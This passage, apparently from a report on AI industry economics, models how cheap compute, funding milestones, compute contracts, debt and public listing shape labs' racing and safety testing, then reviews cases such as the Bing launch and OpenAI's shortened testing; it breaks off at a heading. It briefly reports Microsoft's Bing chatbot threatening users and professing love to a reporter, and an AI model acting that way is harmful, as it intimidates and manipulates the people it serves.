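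The threshold is 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, so a backer whose money kept a third lab racing would add 22 percentage points of risk. But the 75 percent is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size. Risk also rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations if each added lab brings its own hazard.

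In this model, money for safety research reduces risk, but labs offset part of the benefit by speeding up. Suppose the money made each month of safety research 25 percent more productive. If labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But because speed is now less dangerous, labs raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 66 percent.

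A limited budget puts speed and safety in more direct conflict, because a lab must give up some of one to buy more of the other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms in this position. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Giving every firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. Above a critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose from success, and the effect of extra resources on risk is the opposite of that in smaller markets.

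Firms may also hold back without government help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally capable firms both pause while their AI is not too far ahead of safety research, but race once the gap is large. The model does not include funding, but a burst of money could make firms race that would otherwise have paused, if it widened the gap too far before they had a chance to pause.

### When customers pay for accidents

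Competition can also make firms more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for training that makes such mistakes rarer. The model covers only ordinary accidents like these, not catastrophes.

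A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. It gains more from safety than the industry does, because part of its gain is its competitors' loss. Under Tsoy's formulas, a firm's private gain from lower costs is about 2.3 times the industry's when five firms sell moderately similar services. Competition therefore pushes these firms to spend more on safety than they would if they maximized their joint profit. But it can still reduce their total spending on safety, because it leaves each firm with less profit to protect.

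The developer, by contrast, does too little safety work, because the work helps every agency but the developer recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a fixed fee on top of usage at cost, and gets safety benefits that grow with the square root of its safety data. If the agencies also do some safety training, the developer does only about a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. Charging by the token reduces its incentive further, because higher usage prices lead agencies to use the model less.

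In this model, cheaper inference never lowers the combined safety investment and can raise it. Agencies sell more when their AI costs less to run, so each safety improvement prevents more accidents. Total accidents could still grow if usage grew faster than safety improved.

The effect of a subsidy for safety work depends on who does the last part of the work. If the agencies already add their own safety training, they do less when the developer does more, and the final product is no safer. Subsidizing the agencies would make it safer. If the developer does all the safety training, the subsidy should go to the developer. A cloud provider that paid only for a lab's safety training might therefore save the lab's customers money without making their products any safer.

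### Paying labs to report danger

A funder or government might instead reward labs for warning others about dangerous capabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows how this can backfire. The paper's opening example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic could build such a model. Public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

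In Ding's model, one lab may find proof of a hazard, and its rival can't see how advanced the lab is. If the lab issues a warning, defenders protect themselves. The warning also gives the rival evidence that the danger is real, which discourages speeding up, and that the lab is ahead, which encourages it. In the numerical example, the rival gains 4 from speeding up if the lab is ahead and loses 6 otherwise, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the chance that the lab is ahead exceeds 60 percent. Of all labs that find the hazard, 70 percent are ahead, which is above that threshold.

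If all those labs published warnings, the rival would always speed up. But advanced labs lose more when a rival chases them, so they stay silent more often. This lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced labs, and the rival speeds up only some of the time.

A reward for reporting, such as money, publicity or legal protection, brings out more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. If the reward is large enough, the rival speeds up after every warning.

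| Reward for reporting | Warnings that speed up the rival | Change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 percentage points |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 points |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 points |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 points |

Without a reward, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in this model, because a lab that would lose from an accident and has to pay to report the hazard gives a warning only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A moderate reward can improve on this when the lab would bear little of the harm from an accident, but a large one leads labs to give warnings that do more harm than good.

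A confidential channel to defenders works better. With a reward of 3.25, the share of public warnings that speed up the rival falls from 61 to 8 percent when the channel is added, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders.

### Why the models disagree

Tsoy can reach the opposite conclusion about cheap compute from Jensen and colleagues largely because different people bear the harm in the two models. A travel agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, and those mistakes affect how much it will pay the developer. In a race toward a catastrophe, most of the damage falls on people who have no contract with any lab. Gan leaves that damage out of the labs' calculations and still finds that they race much faster than they would if they decided together, because each lab also ignores the harm to its rivals.

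Customers also reward only the safety they can see, and they rarely see testing for disasters. Cheap compute could therefore make a lab's products more reliable in everyday use while its work on rare dangers falls behind, and customer satisfaction surveys would show only the improvement.

The size of the winner's advantage also matters. If a one-month lead improved the odds of winning only half as much, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's three-lab race would fall from 75 to 49 percent. It would fall much further if every lab immediately published what it learned, because no lab could then get ahead. Tsoy avoids the issue by assuming that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of business.

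Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a large first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. When the advantage is small, they find that firms may wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. In that case, cheap compute might speed up deployment that would otherwise be too slow.

The AI market has features of both cases, since customers can switch providers quickly but a lead in research may grow. In the race models, danger increases with the value of an early lead.

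### Clouds that back several labs

None of these models closely matches a cloud provider that sells compute to competing labs, owns shares in some of them and builds its own AI models. In Jensen and colleagues' paper, someone who wants to increase safety sets the price developers face, whereas a cloud provider wants profit. The model still helps distinguish between kinds of support.

Suppose a lab buys $5 billion of compute a year. One provider offers it a 20 percent discount, and another offers $1 billion of free credits. Both offers are worth $1 billion on that year's purchases, but only the discount lowers the price of additional compute. If the lab can already buy as much as it wants at the market price, the credits leave its choices unchanged in the model, as would cash or generous terms on shares.

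Cash matters more to a lab that can't pay for the compute it wants, like Anthropic in early 2025. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which labs have limited budgets, fits that case better. The extra money would bring powerful AI sooner, but it could either increase or reduce safety.

The case in which a large, one-sided subsidy raises safety does not match the industry well. Several rich firms back competing labs, and if they all give similar discounts, no lab gets far enough ahead to ease off. The effect is then similar to a general fall in the price of compute, which lowers safety when θ is above the dividing line. The funding may also keep more labs in the race. A provider with shares in several labs may want less racing, but the labs usually choose their own safety spending.

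In the model, developers can buy as many chips as they want at the going price. But when chips are scarce, giving one lab priority access also holds back its rivals. The effect on safety then depends on whether that lab was already ahead, how large its lead becomes, and how its rivals respond.

### What nobody has measured

θ may be the most important number in these models, and nobody has measured it for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew. But harmlessness in conversation is a long way from the risk of a catastrophe, and the study compared model sizes rather than amounts of compute.

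A lab could roughly estimate θ from its own records. For each new model, it would need to know how much compute went into performance and how much it took to match the previous model's failure rate. If safety compute grew faster than performance compute, θ would be above the dividing line and a general subsidy would tend to lower safety. For example, with square-root returns, doubling performance takes four times the compute. Keeping the model equally safe would then take twice the safety compute if θ is 0.5 and eight times as much if θ is 1.5.

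Outsiders can't do this calculation, because labs don't publish how much compute they spend on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a share of 5 percent. According to one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but the accounts don't divide that between capability and safety. The division would be hard to audit, since some safety research also makes models more capable.

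The size of the discounts is also secret in most cases, and so is the value of a month's lead to a lab. Economists could estimate the value of a lead from how customers' spending changes after each major release. The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. A lab can count how often its model fails a test, but it has to guess how well the test predicts a disaster that has never happened.

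## How the terms of funding reward speed

A lab that receives $10 billion without conditions can spend an extra month testing its next model and keep all the money. If the backer instead pays half now and the rest only when the model comes out by December, that month of testing could cost the lab $5 billion. Compute contracts create a different pressure, because the lab has to pay for the compute even when it has nothing new to sell. Lenders and shareholders can also make waiting more expensive.

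### What a missed milestone costs

Milestone funding is investment that a backer releases in parts as a lab meets stated conditions. A lab that misses a milestone loses the difference between the backer's terms and those of the next best offer. It doesn't lose the full value of the payment, because it keeps the shares it would have handed over.

A release deadline in a funding deal puts more pressure on a lab that struggles to attract other investors. Suppose a backer will pay $5 billion for new shares if a lab releases its model by December, and another investor would pay $4 billion for the same shares at any time. If a month of extra testing lowers the chance of meeting the deadline from 90 to 60 percent, the delay costs the lab 30 percent of the $1 billion difference, or $300 million on average. If the other investor would also pay $5 billion, the deadline puts no pressure on the lab.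 If nobody else would invest, missing the deadline might mean canceling the next training run.

### Amazon's payment to OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI and promised another $35 billion if the lab went public or made a major AI breakthrough, according to *Financial Times* reporting that 张 summarizes.

When funding depends on a lab listing its shares on a stock exchange, the lab benefits from whatever attracts investors, such as growing revenue and a recent successful model. This could encourage it to release a model shortly before the share sale. But a company preparing to list must also disclose its risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them, so it has more to lose by hiding a safety problem.

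A funding condition that requires a breakthrough rewards fast research more than early release. If OpenAI could satisfy Amazon with an internal result, it could collect the money and still test the model for months before releasing it. The race would speed up anyway, because safety researchers would compete for chips with the teams working toward the breakthrough.

Amazon then paid without waiting for either event. It bought $13.7 billion of the promised shares in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion in July, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news item on Amazon's quarterly filing. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) also describes the package as originally conditional.

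A change in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft seems to have mattered more than the stated milestones. People familiar with the deal said Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April, which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with cloud services. Amazon wanted a customer for its cloud and its Trainium chips, and waiting for a listing would have left OpenAI with less money to spend on them.

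The early payment shows that a milestone binds a lab only as long as the backer wants to enforce it. The conditions may still have influenced OpenAI before the payments arrived, since it couldn't be sure that Amazon would waive them. But OpenAI had received all the money before it released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so it can't have hurried either release to unlock a payment. OpenAI may also take similar conditions less seriously in the future.

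### Google's and Amazon's offers to Anthropic

Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more through December 2030. Zinner reports that access depends partly on certain compute agreements with other companies and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the money tied to it. Anthropic had drawn nothing by the end of June. In November, Google bought shares in the public listing, which reduced the offer by up to $10 billion, so as little as $10 billion may remain.

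A revenue target rewards sales rather than research, but it affects a release only when the lab is close to missing it. Suppose a lab would earn $60 billion over twelve months if it released a model on time and $59.5 billion if it waited a month. A target of $55 billion wouldn't affect its decision, but if the target were $59.8 billion, waiting would cause the lab to miss it. Because managers can't predict revenue exactly, they might hurry even when they expect to beat the target by a wider margin.

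Anthropic blacked out Google's targets, according to Rijo, but says it has exceeded them in the past. If the targets are fixed, Anthropic should meet them easily in the coming year. Even if its quarterly revenue stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026, its twelve-month total would climb to about $68 billion by mid-2027, as the much smaller quarters of late 2025 and early 2026 dropped out. A month's delay would put the funding at risk only if the targets rose almost as steeply as that total.

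Amazon's funding offer to Anthropic rewards the use of compute. In April 2026, Amazon promised up to $20 billion on top of an immediate $5 billion, according to AllMind's investor guide, *Anthropic IPO Preview*. About $15 billion of the $20 billion was still available in October, in steps of $5 billion that each depend on a compute capacity milestone.

Amazon's capacity milestones give Anthropic a reason to add chips quickly, and a lab with more chips can train its next model sooner. But Anthropic could meet a milestone without releasing anything, and could use the chips for safety research. The milestones may also depend on how fast Amazon builds, in which case Anthropic couldn't reach them early by cutting its own testing. Anthropic redacted the amounts of capacity, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the milestones are.

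These offers probably put little pressure on Anthropic now. Anthropic says it raised about $117.6 billion before fees from share sales in November alone, while Google's and Amazon's remaining offers total $25 billion to $35 billion. The offers would matter more if the share price collapsed and other investors lost interest, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to miss a revenue target.

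### Minimum payments for compute

A take-or-pay commitment requires a buyer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on these terms, according to the amended filing of November 2, 2026, which Sean analyzes.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Yearly average | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
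| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. For example, if it used only $8 billion of Amazon's services in a year with an $11 billion minimum, it would owe Amazon another $3 billion and get nothing in return. The contracts set totals over many years, so the real yearly minimums may differ from the averages in the table.

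These minimums have been growing. Microsoft's was $30 billion when the companies announced their deal in November 2025, and Google's rose by $6.8 billion in the week between Anthropic's first filing and the amendment, as Rijo reports. Labs accept such terms partly to avoid the high prices Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter. A firm commitment also helps a supplier justify a data center it might not build for a customer who could leave.

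Anthropic's total commitments, including leases and chips, require about $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would bring in about $67.8 billion over twelve months. Anthropic therefore needs to grow or use its savings to meet these commitments, and it also has to pay its staff. Kahn reports that the company told investors in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

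### Contracts that either side can end

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI commit it to much less than their headline figures. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments at first while capacity was still growing. Either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the full-term total, but Anthropic could leave long before paying that much.

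The companies have since expanded the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the contracts' initial periods end, in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the last contract would end around the end of June. Paying the full rate from December through June would cost $21.7 billion, or 18 percent of the maximum. The actual bill would be smaller because one contract would end earlier.

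A right to cancel lets Anthropic stop paying for chips it doesn't need, which reduces the pressure to earn revenue and makes it easier to delay a product. But SpaceXAI, which develops rival models, can cancel too. A lab that might lose a large share of its chips in three months has a reason to finish a training run while it still has them. Take-or-pay contracts avoid this problem because the supplier can't easily leave either.

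### What is known about OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI may have made larger commitments than Anthropic, but the public knows much less about their terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor newsletter's count of compute contracts, puts OpenAI's commitments at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI can partly cancel $42.4 billion of contracts with the chipmaker Cerebras and the cloud company CoreWeave. Neither suppliers' filings nor company announcements disclose whether it can cancel the other $688 billion.

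The newsletter classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and none of OpenAI's. This doesn't show that OpenAI has more freedom, because Anthropic had to publish its terms to list its shares and OpenAI hasn't had to. If even a quarter of OpenAI's $688 billion in contracts is unavoidable, it owes $172 billion, more than the $130 billion it reportedly holds. But it would probably pay over many years and could use revenue as well as savings.

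### Do fixed bills force early release?

Large bills should not make a lab release models sooner if it owes the same amount either way. Suppose a lab owes $1 billion this month and would earn $1.5 billion by releasing a new model now, or $1.2 billion by waiting. After paying the bill, it would have $500 million left if it released now and $200 million if it waited, so waiting would cost it $300 million. Waiting would cost the same amount if the lab owed nothing.

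This reasoning fails when the lab is short of cash. Suppose a lab has $900 million in the bank, earns $600 million a month, and owes $1 billion a month for compute. Releasing a new model would raise its monthly revenue to $1.1 billion. Until then, it runs short by $400 million a month, so it can spend two months testing the model, but a third would make it miss a payment. If it could cut its compute bill to $500 million a month during testing, it could wait as long as it liked.

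A financially sound lab might borrow to cover the third month, but lenders may doubt that it is sound, as they may in a price war. If the lab tells them that a dangerous flaw caused the delay, they may become even more nervous.

Fixed bills and funding that depends on revenue put more pressure on a lab together than either would alone. The lab can't earn the money for a large commitment by waiting, and if it misses a revenue target, it may lose access to the funding it was counting on for next year's bills.

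Prepaid capacity can also make delay more expensive, even for a rich lab. Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million of extra revenue a month and need $150 million of chip time to serve customers. Waiting a month would lose $350 million for a lab that pays for compute as it uses it, but the full $500 million for a lab that has already paid for the chips, because leaving them idle saves it nothing.

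This effect would be modest at Anthropic, which spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Prepayment would raise its cost of a delay from about 85 cents to 100 cents for each dollar of lost sales. The effect would be larger for a lab that spends half its revenue on inference.

Prepaid capacity can also influence rivals. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that a firm can discourage competitors by paying for capacity in advance, because competitors then know that producing more will be cheap for the firm. Rivals can similarly expect a lab with years of prepaid chips to compete hard for customers. They might respond by giving up on those customers or by trying to reach them first.

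### Using spare chips for safety research

While it waits, a lab can use its prepaid chips for testing. Testing a model mostly means running it on many tasks, so chips meant for customers suit the work well. In the example, the lab has $150 million of chip time to spare during the month. If its researchers can use all of it, prepayment doesn't make waiting more expensive. A lab that pays as it goes loses $350 million of profit and spends $150 million on chips for testing, a total of $500 million. The lab with prepaid chips also loses $500 million, but pays nothing extra for testing.

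Prepayment still makes waiting more expensive if the researchers can't use all the chips. If they need only $50 million of chip time, waiting costs $400 million for a lab that pays as it goes and $500 million for a lab with prepaid chips, unless the prepaid lab finds another use for the remaining $100 million of capacity.

Whether spare chips make a lab safer depends on who gets them. The most obvious alternative to safety work is training the next model, which a lab can do without extra safety researchers. If the chips went to training, the current model would spend longer in testing, but its successor would arrive sooner. Managers under pressure to grow have a reason to favor training.

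Anthropic had few spare chips in the third quarter of 2026, so using chips for safety research left fewer for serving customers or training models, and replacing them was expensive. Its largest commitments, though, run well into the 2030s. If demand grows more slowly than expected, Anthropic could have plenty of prepaid capacity for safety research, but it would have less revenue to pay the researchers.

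### Debt and risk-taking

Debt can make a lab take more risk even when it can cover its current bills. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), James Brander and Tracy Lewis model two firms that choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. If demand is weak, an indebted firm defaults and its lenders take what is left. Shareholders benefit only if demand is strong, so they want the firm to produce the larger amount that suits strong demand. Its rival expects this and produces less. Each firm therefore has a reason to borrow, but when both do, they produce more and earn less.

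A similar calculation applies to when a lab releases a model. Suppose a lab will certainly be worth $10 billion if it tests for another month. If it releases now, it has an 80 percent chance of being worth $12 billion and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing because of an accident. Releasing now is worth $9.6 billion on average, so a lab without debt should wait.

| Debt | Owners' average return if the lab waits | Owners' average return if it releases now | Better for the owners |
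|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $9.6 billion | Wait |
| $2 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | No difference |
| $6 billion | $4 billion | $4.8 billion | Release now |

With $6 billion of debt, the owners gain $800 million on average by releasing early, and the lenders lose $1.2 billion. A take-or-pay commitment can have the same effect, because a supplier that is still owed money also loses if the lab fails.

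Debt can also make firms less aggressive. Brander and Lewis found that this happens when extra production pays off mainly in bad times, since indebted owners care less about those. An early release might fit this case if its main benefit were some revenue before a stronger rival arrived. Evidence from other industries is also mixed. Judith Chevalier found in 1995 that rivals were more likely to open or expand supermarkets in areas where existing chains had taken on heavy debt, which suggests that the rivals expected weaker competition from those chains. A lab with large debts might likewise cut its training budget instead of rushing a release.

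Lenders can protect themselves by charging more or finding someone else to share the risk. For example, Anthropic gives Broadcom notes for chip rent that carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if they are issued during what the contract calls a breach period. The news site The Information reported that Broadcom wouldn't finance production of the chips it was developing with OpenAI unless Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40 percent of them. Microsoft's commitment would protect Broadcom if OpenAI couldn't pay, but it wouldn't give OpenAI a reason to be careful.

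A growing share of the chips that labs use is bought with borrowed money. Augment reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company would owe the debt but would depend on Anthropic's rent to repay it.

Lenders have reason to want more testing than shareholders do, because they share the losses from a disaster but not the profits from a success. They could require it in a loan agreement. But they would need to know which tests matter, and a lender that also sells chips to the lab might lose sales if testing slowed the lab's growth.

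### What a month's delay would cost Anthropic

As a rough estimate from its accounts, delaying a major model by a month might cost Anthropic about $1.8 billion in revenue. Its revenue averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026 and $5.7 billion in the third, and the estimate assumes that a single new model caused the whole rise. That is probably too high for an ordinary release, since some growth came from existing models and new customers. It could be too low if customers left during the delay and didn't come back.

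Adding the $117.6 billion from November to the $131.9 billion Anthropic held at the end of September gives $249.5 billion, before fees and any cash the company has used or generated since September.

| Assumption | Revenue lost | Share of $249.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The model brings one-third of the growth between the two quarters | $0.6 billion | 0.2% |
| The model brings all of that growth | $1.8 billion | 0.7% |
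| The model brings all of that growth, and the delay also drives away 10 percent of existing revenue for a year | $8.6 billion | 3.4% |

Even in the last case, Anthropic would have enough money left to pay the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year more than three times over. It therefore wouldn't need an early release in late 2026 to pay its fixed bills and stay in business. Several long delays could threaten its survival, because its total commitments had reached about $900.9 billion by November 10, though it can end some of them early.

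The estimate also leaves out the value of a research lead. A lab that uses its best model to help build the next one could lose more than a month's sales by waiting. But it can delay the public release and still use the model internally, as long as it doesn't have to finish its safety tests before internal use.

Delaying a model would affect reported profit much more than cash reserves. Losing $1.8 billion of revenue would reduce operating profit by about $1.5 billion, since Anthropic would also avoid the cost of serving those customers. Without the charge for its donation program, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, so one delayed model could have eliminated that profit.

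OpenAI is less able to delay a release. Its savings would last almost three years at its 2026 rate of spending, but it will probably need new investors before then, and a successful release would help convince them to invest.

### Pressure from public shareholders

Listing on a stock exchange gives a company money it never has to repay, but the company must also publish results every three months. Forrester expects public investors to demand predictable growth and profit from Anthropic. A month's delay that once would have worried a few large backers could now show up in a public quarterly report.

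Managers elsewhere respond to this kind of pressure. In a survey of about 400 financial executives published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that 80 percent would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. At an AI lab, safety research could be among the first cuts, because customers wouldn't notice for some time. But training costs far more than safety research, so a lab that wanted to raise its profit quickly might cut training instead, which would slow the race.

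Anthropic's public shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike a delay, but they can't force a change of management. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

This structure protects the founders' judgment, which may or may not favor caution. Mowshowitz concludes from the first filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks Anthropic understates both the danger of its technology and how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety. If the founders want to win the race, freedom from shareholder control lets them spend more on it.

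Like OpenAI's commercial arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could defend a costly delay by citing its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, or the interests of people its conduct affects. But Delaware law already gives directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to make such decisions, and it doesn't require a public benefit corporation to put safety first. If the directors fail to weigh these interests, only shareholders can sue, and in a company of Anthropic's size they must together hold at least $2 million of its shares. A person harmed by a model released too early couldn't sue on that ground.

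The share price can still influence managers who don't fear losing their jobs. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at the offering price, so a 1 percent fall would cost its shareholders over $10 billion, more than the revenue lost in the worst case above. Founders and employees would share that loss, and a lower price would make it more expensive to raise money or attract staff with shares. A delay wouldn't necessarily cause such a fall. Investors might prefer a month of testing to a serious accident, but they would have to believe testing was the real reason for the delay.

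## What happened to safety work and release dates

In late 2026, Anthropic could have paid for months of extra testing, but a lab with enough money to test for longer may still choose to release sooner. The labs' record since 2022 includes hurried launches, weakened promises and some costly delays. Attributing any of these to a funder should require evidence that its money, terms or requests changed what the lab did. Attributing one to a subsidized rival should require evidence that the lab reacted to the rival, which labs often admit, and that the rival would have been slower without the subsidy, which is much harder to establish.

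### Bing and Bard

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August and was still testing it. It released the model on March 14, five weeks after the Bing launch. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting the model into Bing so soon. Within days of the launch, the chatbot had produced threats against some users and a declaration of love for a *New York Times* reporter. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions.

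Microsoft is the clearest case of a funder moving faster than the lab it funded, in this case OpenAI. It had little to lose in search, where Google dominated, and its CEO, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft also didn't need to pressure OpenAI, because its investment had come with a license to the technology.

Google had held back its own chatbot technology for more than a year. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI principles group had overruled her own team's risk evaluation, which had found that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that senior leaders made the decision and had approved only a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

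Competition from OpenAI clearly hurried Google. OpenAI had trained its models on a supercomputer that Microsoft built for it, so Microsoft's support probably affected the timing. But nobody knows how much later ChatGPT would have appeared if OpenAI had bought its compute on ordinary terms or found another backer.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had struggled to get compute. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* quotes his remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Press reports that month, citing people familiar with the team, said OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's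 requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team, and CEO Sam Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

The promise covered a fixed amount of compute, so more compute from a backer could shrink safety's share of the total even if OpenAI kept its promise in full. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, it owed the team 20, which would be only 2 percent of the total once OpenAI had 1,000 units. TokenFeed, a small news site, reports that Florida's 2026 lawsuit accuses OpenAI of allocating just 1 to 2 percent of its computing resources, apparently to safety. Even if accurate, that figure wouldn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

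There is no public evidence that Microsoft, which supplied the chips, asked OpenAI to give the team less. ChatGPT's users and the next model both needed a lot of compute, and the team's leaders had fallen out with Altman because Sutskever had voted to dismiss him in November 2023. Any of these could explain the refusals. Cheap products may have made the shortage worse by attracting more users, but OpenAI hasn't published how it divided its chips.

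### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch ahead of Google's and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A private suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), makes a similar claim and alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team. When the *Washington Post* reported on the compressed testing in July 2024, OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

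If the allegations are true, OpenAI hurried because of competition from Google DeepMind, which is funded by search profits. But OpenAI would have had the same reason to launch first if Google DeepMind had been an independent company with ordinary investors. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes", which could describe almost any competitor.

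In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a competitor sped up a US lab, but DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund, not a cloud provider.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. Some had less than a week with o3, a model built to reason step by step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that it had relatively little time to test o3. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true, since software can run in a day many tests that once took people weeks, but automation helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for.

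OpenAI wasn't short of money at the time. Two weeks before the report, it had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SoftBank could reduce its share if OpenAI didn't reorganize its corporate structure by the end of the year, but no known condition concerned o3. The episode suggests that labs may shorten testing even when they are well funded. It doesn't show that the new money caused the shorter tests, since they could also have been a response to R1, which had appeared less than three months earlier.

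OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, that month. A clause in the new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The policy doesn't mention funders, but a backer could still trigger the clause indirectly by helping a less careful lab release a dangerous model.

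Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that normally accompanies a major model. It published a short report about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model before release. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the transparency promises it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The late report doesn't show that the testing was late, and Google could easily have paid someone to finish the report on time. The delay may have come from pressure to answer a rival or from treating the paperwork as a low priority. Google funded the model itself, so pressure from an outside backer doesn't explain the delay.

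In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework and told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The model was the first that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, and it was part of the company's effort to regain the lead in coding. Its main rivals in that market were Anthropic, which cloud providers backed, and Google, which funded its own AI work.

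### Dropping the promise to pause

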